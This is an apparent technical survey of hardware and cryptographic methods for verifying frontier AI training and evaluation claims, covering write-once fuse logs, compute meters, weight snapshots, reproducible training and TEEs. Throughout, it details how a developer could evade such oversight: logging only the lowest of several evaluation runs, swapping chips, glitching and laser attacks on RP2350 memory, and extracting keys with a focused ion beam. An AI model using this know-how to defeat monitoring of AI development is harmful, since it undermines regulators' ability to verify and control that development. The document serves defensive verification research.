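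If a program drops an entry before hashing it, the chain joins the entries on either side, and a burned hash will still match the incomplete log. The recorder can expose such gaps by numbering events as they happen. Training logs may be easier to keep up with than these workloads if each chip reports only once an hour.

A crash or power cut can also erase entries that a program has already reported as logged, because the operating system usually holds new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured the overhead of preventing this loss. The paper's prototype checks requests to an AI system against a policy, logs each decision and returns a signed receipt showing whether the entry is safely on disk.

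The prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds, when it didn't wait for the disk. Waiting for the disk on every entry cut that to about 240 a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. Extra processor threads didn't help, because entries have to be written in order. Hashing was much faster than writing to disk, and the prototype built and signed a Merkle tree of 100,000 entries in 97 milliseconds.

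At 240 entries a second, it could keep up with hourly reports from 100,000 chips (about 28 a second), but not with reports every minute (nearly 1,700 a second). A recorder could write the more frequent reports to disk in batches. The receipts help in an audit because without them a developer can blame a crash for any missing entry. That excuse is much weaker if the verifier holds a receipt for an entry that was safely on disk.

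### How many hashes fit

A SHA-256 hash stored with a count that exposes later writing takes 265 bits. The RP2350's array has 98,304 bits, so it could hold 370 such hashes with their counts if all of it were free. The table compares this array with three other memories. *OTP mapping (OTP)* gives the figure for the STM32N6, a family of small processors.

| Memory | Bits | Hashes | One a day lasts | One an hour lasts | Even spacing over a 100-day run |
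|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM fuse array | About 4,000 | 15 | 15 days | 15 hours | 160 hours |
| STM32N6 | 12,032 | 45 | 45 days | 45 hours | 53 hours |
| RP2350 | 98,304 | 370 | About a year | 15 days | 6.5 hours |
| Four-megabit PROM | 4.2 million | About 15,800 | 43 years | 22 months | 9 minutes |

The PROM is the OTP EPROM that Molnar and colleagues priced for voting machines, so its much greater capacity comes with much weaker permanence.

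The real figures for the RP2350 are lower. Eleven of its 24-bit rows hold 264 bits, one too few, so a hash that starts on a fresh row takes twelve rows and the array holds 341 hashes. With the chip's own error correction, each row stores only 16 bits of data. A hash then takes seventeen rows, and the array holds 240 hashes, enough for about eight months at one a day. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350* (2024), a product brief, describes the memory as intended for storing keys, and any keys stored there leave less room for hashes.

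Using more chips makes room for more hashes. A thousand RP2350s used in turn could record a hash every minute for more than eight months, but the auditor would have to read all thousand and keep track of their order.

### The interval between hashes

Suppose the recorder writes a hash of the log to write-once storage every midnight. At 10 a.m., a test finds two dangerous results and the log records a 2. At 3 p.m., the developer changes the 2 to a 1. The midnight hash is then computed from the altered log, so later checks against it won't reveal the change. Entries added since the last permanent hash are only as secure as the ordinary disk that holds them.

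Storing hashes more often fills the memory sooner. On the RP2350, going from one hash a day to one an hour shortens the developer's window for altering records before they are hashed from 24 hours to one, but fills the memory in about two weeks instead of a year. For a run of fixed length, the shortest regular interval is the length of the run divided by the number of hashes that fit in the memory.

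Schneier and Kelsey faced the same trade-off in deciding how often a logging machine should contact the trusted one. They suggested matching the interval to how often one expects a break-in. That advice does not help when the adversary owns the machine and always has access to it. The interval should then depend on how soon after an event the developer has a reason to rewrite its record. Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that learns only later which few of its many documents are incriminating. If it has time-stamped a log of each day's documents, it can no longer alter them unnoticed. But a bad evaluation result is incriminating within seconds, so a developer could rewrite it before the next hash is stored.

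It therefore makes sense to burn one hash a day and keep the rest for evaluations and serious incidents. In a 100-day run, the daily hashes would use 100 of the RP2350's 370 places and leave 270. The recorder should burn an evaluation's hash before anyone at the developer can see the score, so that nobody has time to change it. A daily hash is useful even when nothing happens, because the auditor expects one every day and will notice if the recorder was off.

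The recorder can also protect the log between fuse burns by storing hourly hashes on a write-once disc or in a sealed coprocessor, and burning only the daily hash into fuses. Anyone changing a two-hour-old entry would then have to replace the disc or defeat the coprocessor.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash does not show who wrote an entry; that requires a digital signature. It also does not show whether the entry was true when the recorder received it.

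A developer could also run two recorders, each with its own chip and its own consistent history, and decide later which history to show. Both chains would pass every test described above. Crosby and Wallach rely on auditors comparing the roots they have received, which exposes a logger that has shown them different histories. It doesn't expose a developer who shows every auditor the same log and keeps the other one secret.

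Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest chain hash in their own logs. Anyone who wanted to replace one log would then have to replace the others to match. That is hard when the machines belong to different organisations, but much easier when they all belong to the developer.

Finally, the log itself may be lost. If the disks fail or the developer wipes them, nobody can reconstruct the log from its 32-byte hash. Haber and Stornetta treat a time-stamp as invalid if its holder cannot produce the document, and a verifier could likewise count a missing log as a failed audit. It would be better to discover the loss early, so the auditor can ask every week during the run for a few randomly chosen entries and their proofs, at about three kilobytes per proof. A developer that discards any entries then risks being caught.

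## Whether the entries are true: compute, training steps and evaluation results

Fuses preserve a false entry just as well as a true one, so the verifier has to check each entry against other evidence. The available evidence depends on whether the entry concerns computing power, training or an evaluation.

### Operations on one chip

AI chips already have performance counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips. Engineers use them to find bugs and bottlenecks. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the user can also reset them. A developer could run a chip for 100 days, reset its counter on day 60 and have the chip sign the reading on day 100. The signed entry would leave out the first 60 days of work.

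O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that would count much the same things but be outside the user's control. The meters would reset only on permitted occasions, such as the renewal of a licence. The connection between the meter and the part of the chip that signs the reading also needs protection, because an attacker could change the reading on its way without touching the meter. So far the proposal is only a list of requirements, and they leave it to future research to work out how to prevent resets and protect the readings.

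Electricity use provides a cross-check on recorded compute. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider electricity use difficult to falsify without physically modifying the hardware. If a chip's compute meter showed no activity for a month but the chip drew full power throughout, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

### Operations across a cluster

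Even an accurate count of operations does not show what they were for. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who says that 80% of a data centre answers users' questions and 20% trains models, when all of it is being used for one training run. The developer could also describe one long run as several unrelated short ones. If a law applies to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the verifier needs to know which operations went into which model.

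Petrie and Aarne's system, FlexHEG, attaches a small computer called a guarantee processor to each AI chip and protects both with an enclosure. In its simplest use, called transparent logging, the processor copies the chip's memory at random times and stores a hash of each copy in secure hardware. It can also log which programs the chip ran and how it communicated with other chips. At an audit, the developer hands over the full copies, along with the code and data that account for the changes between them.

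This exposes many of the developer's secrets, and skilled engineers may need a long time to check that nobody has disguised a forbidden run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the logs could stay on site unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or that regulators could receive them after a delay. A log of every operation would also be very large. They estimate 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, so 100,000 chips would produce almost 9 petabytes in 100 days.

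A count of operations takes far less space. Petrie and Aarne describe how the guarantee processors could keep one for a whole cluster.

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory, and its guarantee processor sets the chip's count to zero.
2. The processor counts the operations that its chip performs.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the processor first sends its full list of counts.
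4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With lists, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster typically exchange.

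To hide earlier work, the developer might train a model almost to the legal limit, save the weights, and bring them into the cluster as data for a "new" run whose count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the processor log a hash of all incoming data. An auditor would have to confirm that people had produced the data, or the data would have to be held for a time before entering the cluster. They estimate that, with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> in stages.

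The method also misses work that never contributes to a message. If a thousand chips try to solve a problem and only the successful one sends its answer to the model in training, the total omits the work of the other 999. Each chip's count still comes from its performance counters, programs or power use, so any error in that count carries over into the total.

### Snapshots of the weights

During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, which change at every step. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using these weights as a fingerprint of the run. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip, copy the weights it holds to the developer's storage and compute a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before a copy was made.

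The chip would either store the hash in memory that only its built-in software can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts. After sending it, the chip would not resume work until the server had acknowledged the hash.

Fuses could hold these hashes. Shavit assumes that a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, or about ten in a 100-day run. IBM's fuse array has room for fifteen hashes, so a chip would run out of space in only about one such run in twenty. An array as large as the RP2350's would last about ten years at ten days per snapshot.

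Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, because one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. If a fraction q of the developer's chips hold such a snapshot, the chance of missing all of them in k random inspections is (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>. To catch the run with probability p, the inspectors therefore need

k ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

Shavit works this out for several sizes of run. A run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, spread over a year, would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed, which is 0.314% of the chips if the developer owns 100,000. Inspectors look at the snapshots from the past 30 days. The chance that a chip took at least one in that time is 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95%, so q is about 0.298%. Inspectors need to check 771 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run.

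| Operations in the run | Inspections a year if the developer has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit can't prove a violation, so these figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. A verifier who wants to catch a run as it reaches the limit has to plan as if the limit were half as high.

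Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Faster chips or a larger world stock would increase the number.

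The hashes have limits as evidence. Training programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the chip may hash the wrong part. The developer might install the logging software only shortly before an inspection, unless the chip has to prove earlier that it is running the software. Chips of this kind also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer lets the verifier monitor.

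### From a snapshot to the training data

A snapshot alone doesn't show how large the model was or what data it was trained on. Shavit would require the developer to explain each snapshot with a training transcript, which consists of the training data in the order they were used, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The developer would need a transcript even for small runs, because the verifier can't otherwise tell whether a snapshot came from a small run or a large one.

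A hash of the transcript commits the developer to one account of the training but does not show that the account is true. In an extreme case, the developer could claim that it never trained the model and that the weights in the snapshot are their random initial values.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tests checks that take less computation than repeating the whole run. The main check relies on a model's tendency to fit its most recent training data best. If the developer says that the model was trained on a certain cookery book between its fifth and sixth checkpoints, the sixth should improve on the fifth noticeably more at predicting that book than at predicting text not used in training.

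They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The effect was visible even when they checked only 1% of the data. At that rate, their new tests would add 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. Repeating any suspicious stretches of training would take additional computation.

The tests were better at detecting missing data than extra data. Choi and colleagues could distinguish an honest stretch of training from one where the developer had secretly left out 5% of the data. But when they secretly added 50% more data to a stretch, the memory test did not detect it, because a verifier cannot test a model on text the verifier does not know about. The extra training did move the weights unusually far between two checkpoints, and so did adding only 5% when the added data was of a different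 kind, computer code. A small amount of extra data in a few stretches would still go undetected.

A developer might also invent a training history that leads to the real final weights. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing one character of the data changes both, so the checkpoints no longer match them.

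This defence requires the developer to have all the data, or at least each large batch, before training on it. It does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates new data during training by attempting tasks. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning has become an important part of frontier training. Shavit's suggestion that chips log a hash of the planned data before training has the same gap.

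### Repeating a run exactly

The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results. But two runs with the same data and settings can end with different weights, because computers round numbers, different chips add them in different orders, and the resulting differences grow over millions of steps. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, and then adds 100, it rounds the answer to 101.

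A verifier who has only the hashes stored in a write-once record cannot tell that two checkpoints are nearly the same, because similar files do not have similar hashes. The verifier could see this by comparing the full checkpoints.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for a developer and an auditor to get identical results on different chips. Both calculate with extra digits and then round. This usually removes the difference between their results, but sometimes the two values fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the developer's chip gets 100.49 and the auditor's gets 100.51, one rounds to 100 and the other to 101. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

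This method produced exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both when training ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million weights) from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per training step.

A burned hash is much more useful if the training run can be repeated exactly. The developer can put the hashes of all its checkpoints in a Merkle tree and burn the root. If the auditor repeats the run and gets a different root, the two parties can find the first checkpoint at which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to rerun only the short stretch between that checkpoint and the previous one.

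Srivastava and colleagues' method lengthened the developer's training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. The auditor has to repeat the entire run and see the weights and the data. They left training across many machines to future work, and all frontier models are trained that way.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data involved. Existing proofs are far too slow for frontier training. According to Srivastava and colleagues, one system took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million weights. Most of these systems also prove a simplified calculation that leaves out the rounding real chips perform.

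*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only small random samples of the real calculation.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the chips hash six intermediate results from each layer of the model. Independent devices also record the traffic between machines.
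3. The auditor picks some steps at random.
4. The developer repeats those steps and proves that the results match the earlier hashes.

The developer has to commit to all the hashes before it learns which steps the auditor will check, since otherwise it could perform only those steps honestly. Write-once memory suits this, provided the auditor can confirm that the developer wrote the hashes in time.

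Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. On a $100 million budget, that is $2 million to $10 million. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips calculate in a repeatable order, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on eight H100s with a much smaller model. The developer would also need 81 terabytes to store the weights from the latest 100 steps.

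Nobody has built the full system, so the word "possible" in the title of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' paper is a forecast. They list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They acknowledge that frontier models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning and mixtures of experts, so the forecast applies to only part of frontier training.

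### Signed bills of materials

A bill of materials is a simpler approach that lists everything that went into a model. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that trains a model for a customer and writes this list itself. The platform hashes the dataset, settings, finished model and logs, then signs the result. These steps took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

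The list is reliable only if the platform is. Customers can't run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record, and it supports only a few standard types of small model. Frontier developers write their own training code and run it on machines they own or control. If such a developer also ran the platform, the platform's signature would be no better evidence than the developer's own statement. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would make the signature independent but would require developers to train on somebody else's system.

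Even an honest platform records only which dataset a customer supplied. It does not detect a dataset that someone has deliberately poisoned.

### What an evaluation entry must contain

A file containing only the score "2" would be poor evidence even if nobody could alter it, because it does not identify the model or the test. A useful entry links the score to the model, the test and other facts.

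| Part of the entry | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights | Test a weaker model than the one it releases |
| Hash of the questions and the scoring program | Switch to an easier version of the test |
| Settings, such as instructions, tools, time limits and number of attempts | Give the model too little time or no tools |
| Evaluator's signature | Present its own score as an outsider's |
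| Hash of the model's full answers | Replace the answers if someone asks to score them again |

The developer can join these parts in one file and commit to it by burning a single hash. An auditor who later receives the file can check each part. Developers often fine-tune a model after testing it, and even slight fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights. The auditor then knows that the score belongs to an earlier version, but not whether the change affected the model's dangerous abilities.

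### Running a test five times

A log can be misleading even if every entry in it is true. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. A developer could run its test of ten dangerous abilities five times and log only the lowest result.

| Run | Dangerous results | What the developer logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 | Nothing |
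| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | Nothing |
| 5 | 2 | Nothing |

If the model has a one-in-five chance of showing a dangerous ability on each of the ten questions, its average score is 2. The log contains a single score of 1, with the right model, test and settings. One run has a 38% chance of scoring 1 or 0, but the lowest score from five runs has a 91% chance of being 1 or 0.

To expose missing results, the recorder burns one bit, or writes a numbered entry, before each test begins and adds the hash of the result afterwards. If the developer runs five tests but records only one result, the auditor sees five starts and can ask for the other four results. The developer may say that those runs crashed, so the rules should require it to log crashes too, with any answers the model had already given. The rules could also count a start without any result as a failed test.

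The developer can still rehearse on a machine that has no recorder. It might try many instructions and time limits, then register one official test with the combination that produced the lowest score. To prevent this, the auditor should set the instructions and time limits itself. It should also choose the questions only after the developer has registered the model's hash, because rehearsing is much less useful if the developer does not know the questions.

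### Evaluations inside protected hardware

An outside evaluator may not want to show its questions to the developer, and the developer may not want to hand over its weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it ran, can keep both secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how both parties would approve the evaluation program in advance. The TEE would run only that program and release only the agreed result. Its signed statement could include the hash of the weights, which the auditor could compare with the hash of the model in use.

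Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two research systems that produce related records. Laminator uses a trusted execution environment to sign statements about a model's training, outputs and statistical properties. Atlas uses Intel's protected hardware to log a model's training and use in a ledger where any edit can be detected.

Published figures on how much a TEE slows computation are incomplete. Srivastava and colleagues report that training inside the H100's TEE carries a performance penalty, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the extra encryption may cause unacceptable delays in some AI work, but neither gives a percentage. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take roughly 3% of its computing power. Their figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate for this encryption alone, not a measurement of the slowdown in an evaluation.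 The slowdown probably matters less in evaluation than in training, since a test that takes hours can run at half speed without much harm.

A bigger concern is that an attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge statements from that chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

A TEE also does not by itself prevent selective reporting. If the developer runs the approved program five times, it gets five valid statements and can show the auditor only the best one. Before each run, the program would need to advance a counter that the developer cannot reset, then include the number in its statement. An auditor who receives statement number 3 would then know to ask for the first two, and could read the counter to check for later runs.

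The score may also be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluations as in its early stages, and Choi and colleagues note that a model's abilities can be hidden from tests that look only at its answers. A TEE can guarantee that the approved questions went to the right model, but not that those questions measure the danger well.

### Chips and sites without a log

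The remaining problem is work that leaves no entry. A developer may report a training run accurately but omit some of the chips used. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want clusters to report which chips they connect. Even then, a few compromised chips could secretly pass training results between two clusters that appear to be separate.

For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check for hidden training runs by elimination. The operator records what every chip did, the verifier checks a sample of those records, and both then work out whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a hidden run. For example, a data centre with 100,000 H100s operating for 100 days has 240 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm what happened in 95% of them, 12 million are left, enough for about 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at full speed.

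This would rule out a secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but not one of 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. To rule out the smaller run, the verifier would have to account for almost 99% of the chip-hours. Idle chip-hours count too, so the operator needs to log them.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what unlogged chips can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run.

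None of this helps with a site that the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to detect, especially as developers get better at spreading one run over many small sites. They would rather track the chips, starting at the few factories that can make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen suitable factories in 2023. But by then chipmakers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that his scheme needs. Governments may be unable to locate some of these chips, so a run small enough to fit on them could go undetected.

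People can sometimes reveal what the hardware does not record. A large secret run needs engineers, electricity and buildings, and Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective. An employee who reports an undeclared site tells inspectors where to look, even though no recorder has logged anything there.

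## When the chip is replaced, misread or copied

Even if a recorder burns a true and complete record into antifuses and nobody alters it, an auditor can still receive a false one. The developer may present a different chip, the circuit that reads the memory may return wrong values, or someone may have copied the secret key the auditor uses to recognise the chip.

### A fresh chip with a false history

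In the running example, the recorder's chip holds a 2, meaning two dangerous results. The developer takes an identical blank chip, has the recorder's software write a 1 on it, and throws the first chip away. Every code, count and lock on the new chip is valid.

Molnar and colleagues relied on the people guarding their voting machines to prevent chips from being replaced. Bethencourt, Boneh and Waters, in *Cryptographic Methods for Storing Ballots on a Voting Machine*, thought the threat too serious to leave to guards, because officials have to carry the chips from the polling place to the counting centre. Anyone who can swap a PROM can first read the old one and copy only the parts they want to keep, so swapping in effect turns write-once memory into rewritable memory. The same is true of recordable CDs.

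The scheme stores the votes on an ordinary USB drive, together with a signature that the machine can extend but nobody can shorten.

1. Before the polls open, the machine generates several thousand pairs of keys. Election officials keep a fingerprint, which is a hash of all the public keys.
2. For each vote, the machine picks an unused secret key at random, signs the vote with it and destroys the key.
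3. When the polls close, the machine signs a last entry that states the total number of votes.

Suppose a developer's recorder starts with ten pairs of keys and signs an entry of 0 on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday. An intruder who takes over the recorder on Wednesday night finds seven unused keys and can sign seven false entries. But the intruder cannot remove Tuesday's entry, because the auditor expects either a signed entry or the unused secret key for each of the ten public keys, and the recorder has destroyed the secret key it used on Tuesday. Substituting a drive with new keys also fails, because its fingerprint is different.

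The second version takes up less space. The machine starts with a secret number. For every entry, it multiplies this number by a value computed from the entry and a random number, then erases the random number. To remove an entry, an attacker would have to divide by that value without knowing the random number. Bethencourt and colleagues prove that anyone who could do this could also solve a standard problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. They estimate that 9,000 votes and the signature fit in less than 650 kilobytes.

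The table shows what an attacker could do undetected under each system.

| What the attacker controls | Votes on a PROM | Votes with an append-only signature |
|---|---|---|
| The removable memory | Change anything | Nothing |
| The removable memory and the machine's internal memory | Change anything | Add votes, but not remove earlier ones |
| The removable memory and the fingerprint that officials receive | Change anything | Change anything |

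The scheme therefore works well against a courier who swaps the drive on the way to the auditor, but is much weaker against a developer that owns the recorder. Bethencourt and colleagues warn that somebody who reads the starting signature from the machine's internal memory may later be able to replace all of its results. A developer could copy that signature on the first day and use it to write a second history with the right fingerprint. The scheme also assumes that the software is correct and deletes each old version of the signature. To meet these conditions, the verifier would itself have to start the recorder and then keep the developer out of it.

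An attacker can also make a genuine record fail the check by damaging the internal memory. For elections, Bethencourt and colleagues recommend a recount from paper receipts if possible, and say that officials should never simply discard the votes. An internal evaluation usually has no paper receipt, so the auditor may have no other record to check.

### Sound memory, false readings

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi publicly offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret value from the RP2350 chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded within the month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries, each of which won the full $20,000. All four required physical access to the chip. Hextree, a security firm the company had commissioned to test the chip, found a further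 weakness.

Two defences protected the secret: a lock on its page of memory, and secure boot, which is supposed to stop the chip from running software that lacks a particular signature. Hextree and three of the winners got past these defences by disturbing the chip at a critical moment, so that it misread its memory or skipped an instruction. The remaining winner, the security company IOActive, read the antifuses directly.

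| Finder | Type of interference | Result | Guarantee it removes | Raspberry Pi's first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Power supply to the memory | The chip started with its debugging access open, whatever its fuses specified | That settings in fuses take effect | No remedy for existing chips |
| Marius Muench | Supply voltage | The chip ran unsigned software | That only approved software runs | Users can burn a fuse that disables the feature involved |
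| Kévin Courdesses | Laser light on the exposed back of the chip | The chip accepted unsigned software as signed | That only approved software runs | No remedy for existing chips |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | A page stayed open to reading and writing when it should have been locked | That a locked page is closed | Users can disable start-up over USB, but then lose USB updates |

The equipment was inexpensive, but the attacks took skill and time. Courdesses built his own laser system, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such home-built systems at less than €1,000. Muench described his entry as a project of several months with many dead ends.

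These attackers wanted a secret, and none of them tried to show an auditor a false record. But if the chip runs the developer's own software, the developer could program it to return a false hash when an auditor asks for the stored one, even though the true hash remains unchanged in the antifuses. Hextree also found that interference early in start-up could corrupt the values that the chip read from its memory.

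False readings last only as long as the interference or false software that causes them, so an auditor can take the chip away, run trusted software on it with a steady power supply, and read it several times. But a chip that acts on its own memory inside the data centre does so without these repeat readings. If it checks a fuse counter to decide which software versions to accept, one false reading at start-up might cause it to accept an old version with a known flaw.

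Hextree's result also weakens the case for relying on page locks to protect a record's blank bits. A developer who got past a lock could burn more bits on the page, and the auditor would need a closing count to notice.

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi announced a revised chip, called A4, that fixes the weaknesses Muench, Courdesses and Hextree found. According to Elektor, an electronics magazine, the company also changed the circuitry around the memory to address what Cullen found. The fixes are in the silicon and don't protect chips that customers already own, so an auditor needs to know which revision a recorder contains.

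Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated how well its interference detectors worked and how much laser attacks would cost. At their most sensitive setting, the detectors caught many voltage disturbances but missed enough to leave attacks feasible. In *Security through Transparency*, a joint paper by people behind all five findings, Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) stress that the attacks worked despite the chip's dedicated countermeasures.

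Raspberry Pi's second challenge offered $20,000 for a practical way to extract a key by measuring the chip while it decrypts its software. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports no winner after almost six months, and the company made the task easier by removing one of the defences. This is mildly encouraging, but the challenge tests the decryption software, not the memory.

### Copying the key

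An auditor can read a stored hash without harming it, since a hash doesn't need to be secret. But if a signing key, which must stay secret, leaks, it loses its value as evidence even though its bits are intact.

Zonenberg and colleagues at IOActive showed that an attacker can read the RP2350's antifuses with a focused ion beam, an instrument laboratories use to examine faulty chips. Under the beam, contacts connected to a written cell look brighter than those connected only to blank cells. The method took one day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument. Manufacturers had claimed for years that antifuses were extremely hard to read, and reading a 256-bit key by imaging the tiny holes in the insulation would have cost more than half a million dollars.

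The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory rents one out for about $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff assistance. Four hours with help would cost $1,460. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) says that a skilled attacker would first need one to two weeks to develop the method on practice chips, then a day or two for each target. Preparing a target chip removes the layers above the memory, which destroys the chip.

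Suppose the recorder's chip holds a signing key. To check that a chip is genuine, the auditor sends it a random number to sign and verifies the signature with the matching public key. This establishes only that the signer has the key. If the developer extracts the key and writes it on a blank chip with a false record, the new chip will also pass the check. A valid signature then no longer identifies the original chip, and the developer can sign as many false histories as it likes.

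IOActive sees little extra risk for products in which every device has its own key, because an attacker who destroys one chip learns only that chip's secret. That is reasonable for a manufacturer worried about somebody copying its software from a million devices. It does not reassure an auditor if the developer is the adversary and owns the recorder, because the developer then needs only one key.

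Pairs of neighbouring cells share a contact, so the image shows whether at least one of the two has been written, but not which. An attacker can still read a key completely if the cells beside it are blank, as is likely on many chips. Raspberry Pi and IOActive therefore recommend writing the opposite bit in each neighbouring cell, so that every pair contains exactly one written cell and all the pairs look the same. IOActive thinks an attacker could probably get around this by using the beam to alter the circuit, but had not tried it. Raspberry Pi also suggests storing a larger block of such pairs and computing the key from a hash of the block.

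Zonenberg and colleagues reported the weakness in September 2024 to Raspberry Pi, which passed the report to Synopsys, the memory's designer. IOActive considers it highly likely that every product using the same family of Synopsys memory on the same manufacturing process is vulnerable. It expects the method to work on other antifuse memories too, but had not tested any. Frontier AI chips are made on much finer processes, so the cost of attacking one could be quite different. Even so, Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers not to assume that any memory on a chip is unreadable.

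A verifier could also use this kind of laboratory work. Reading the cells directly bypasses the chip's own circuits, so false software cannot affect the result. But it destroys the chip, so it would suit only a small sample of recorders or a serious dispute.

### Keys without a stored copy

O'Gara and colleagues propose that each chip generate its own key pair, which keeps the private key out of the manufacturer's files. The key is still exposed to the chip's owner, because the chip has to store it for reuse. O'Gara and colleagues list copying a private key among the main dangers of physical tampering, since whoever copies the key can then report false information.

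A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing a key permanently. No two chips of the same design are exactly alike, and a PUF computes the key from measurements of some of these accidental differences. The key exists only while the chip is using it, so someone who opens an unpowered chip finds no stored key to read.

The key still passes through the chip's wires whenever it is used, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could read it there with fine probes or a laser. The word "unclonable" is therefore a little misleading, because an attacker may be able to copy the key even if nobody can reproduce the physical differences it comes from. An ordinary PUF also protects nothing else on the chip, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, so an attacker could tamper with the meter without touching the PUF.

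*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a way to identify a chip without a secret key. The concern is that owners could extract the keys in Nvidia's chips, whose built-in protection isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Instead, a program makes the many processing units on an AI chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they arrive differs slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The verifier chooses a starting number that alters the race, so an old answer is useless for a new request. Before the chip is sold, the verifier records its answers to many starting numbers, and later asks for some of those answers again.

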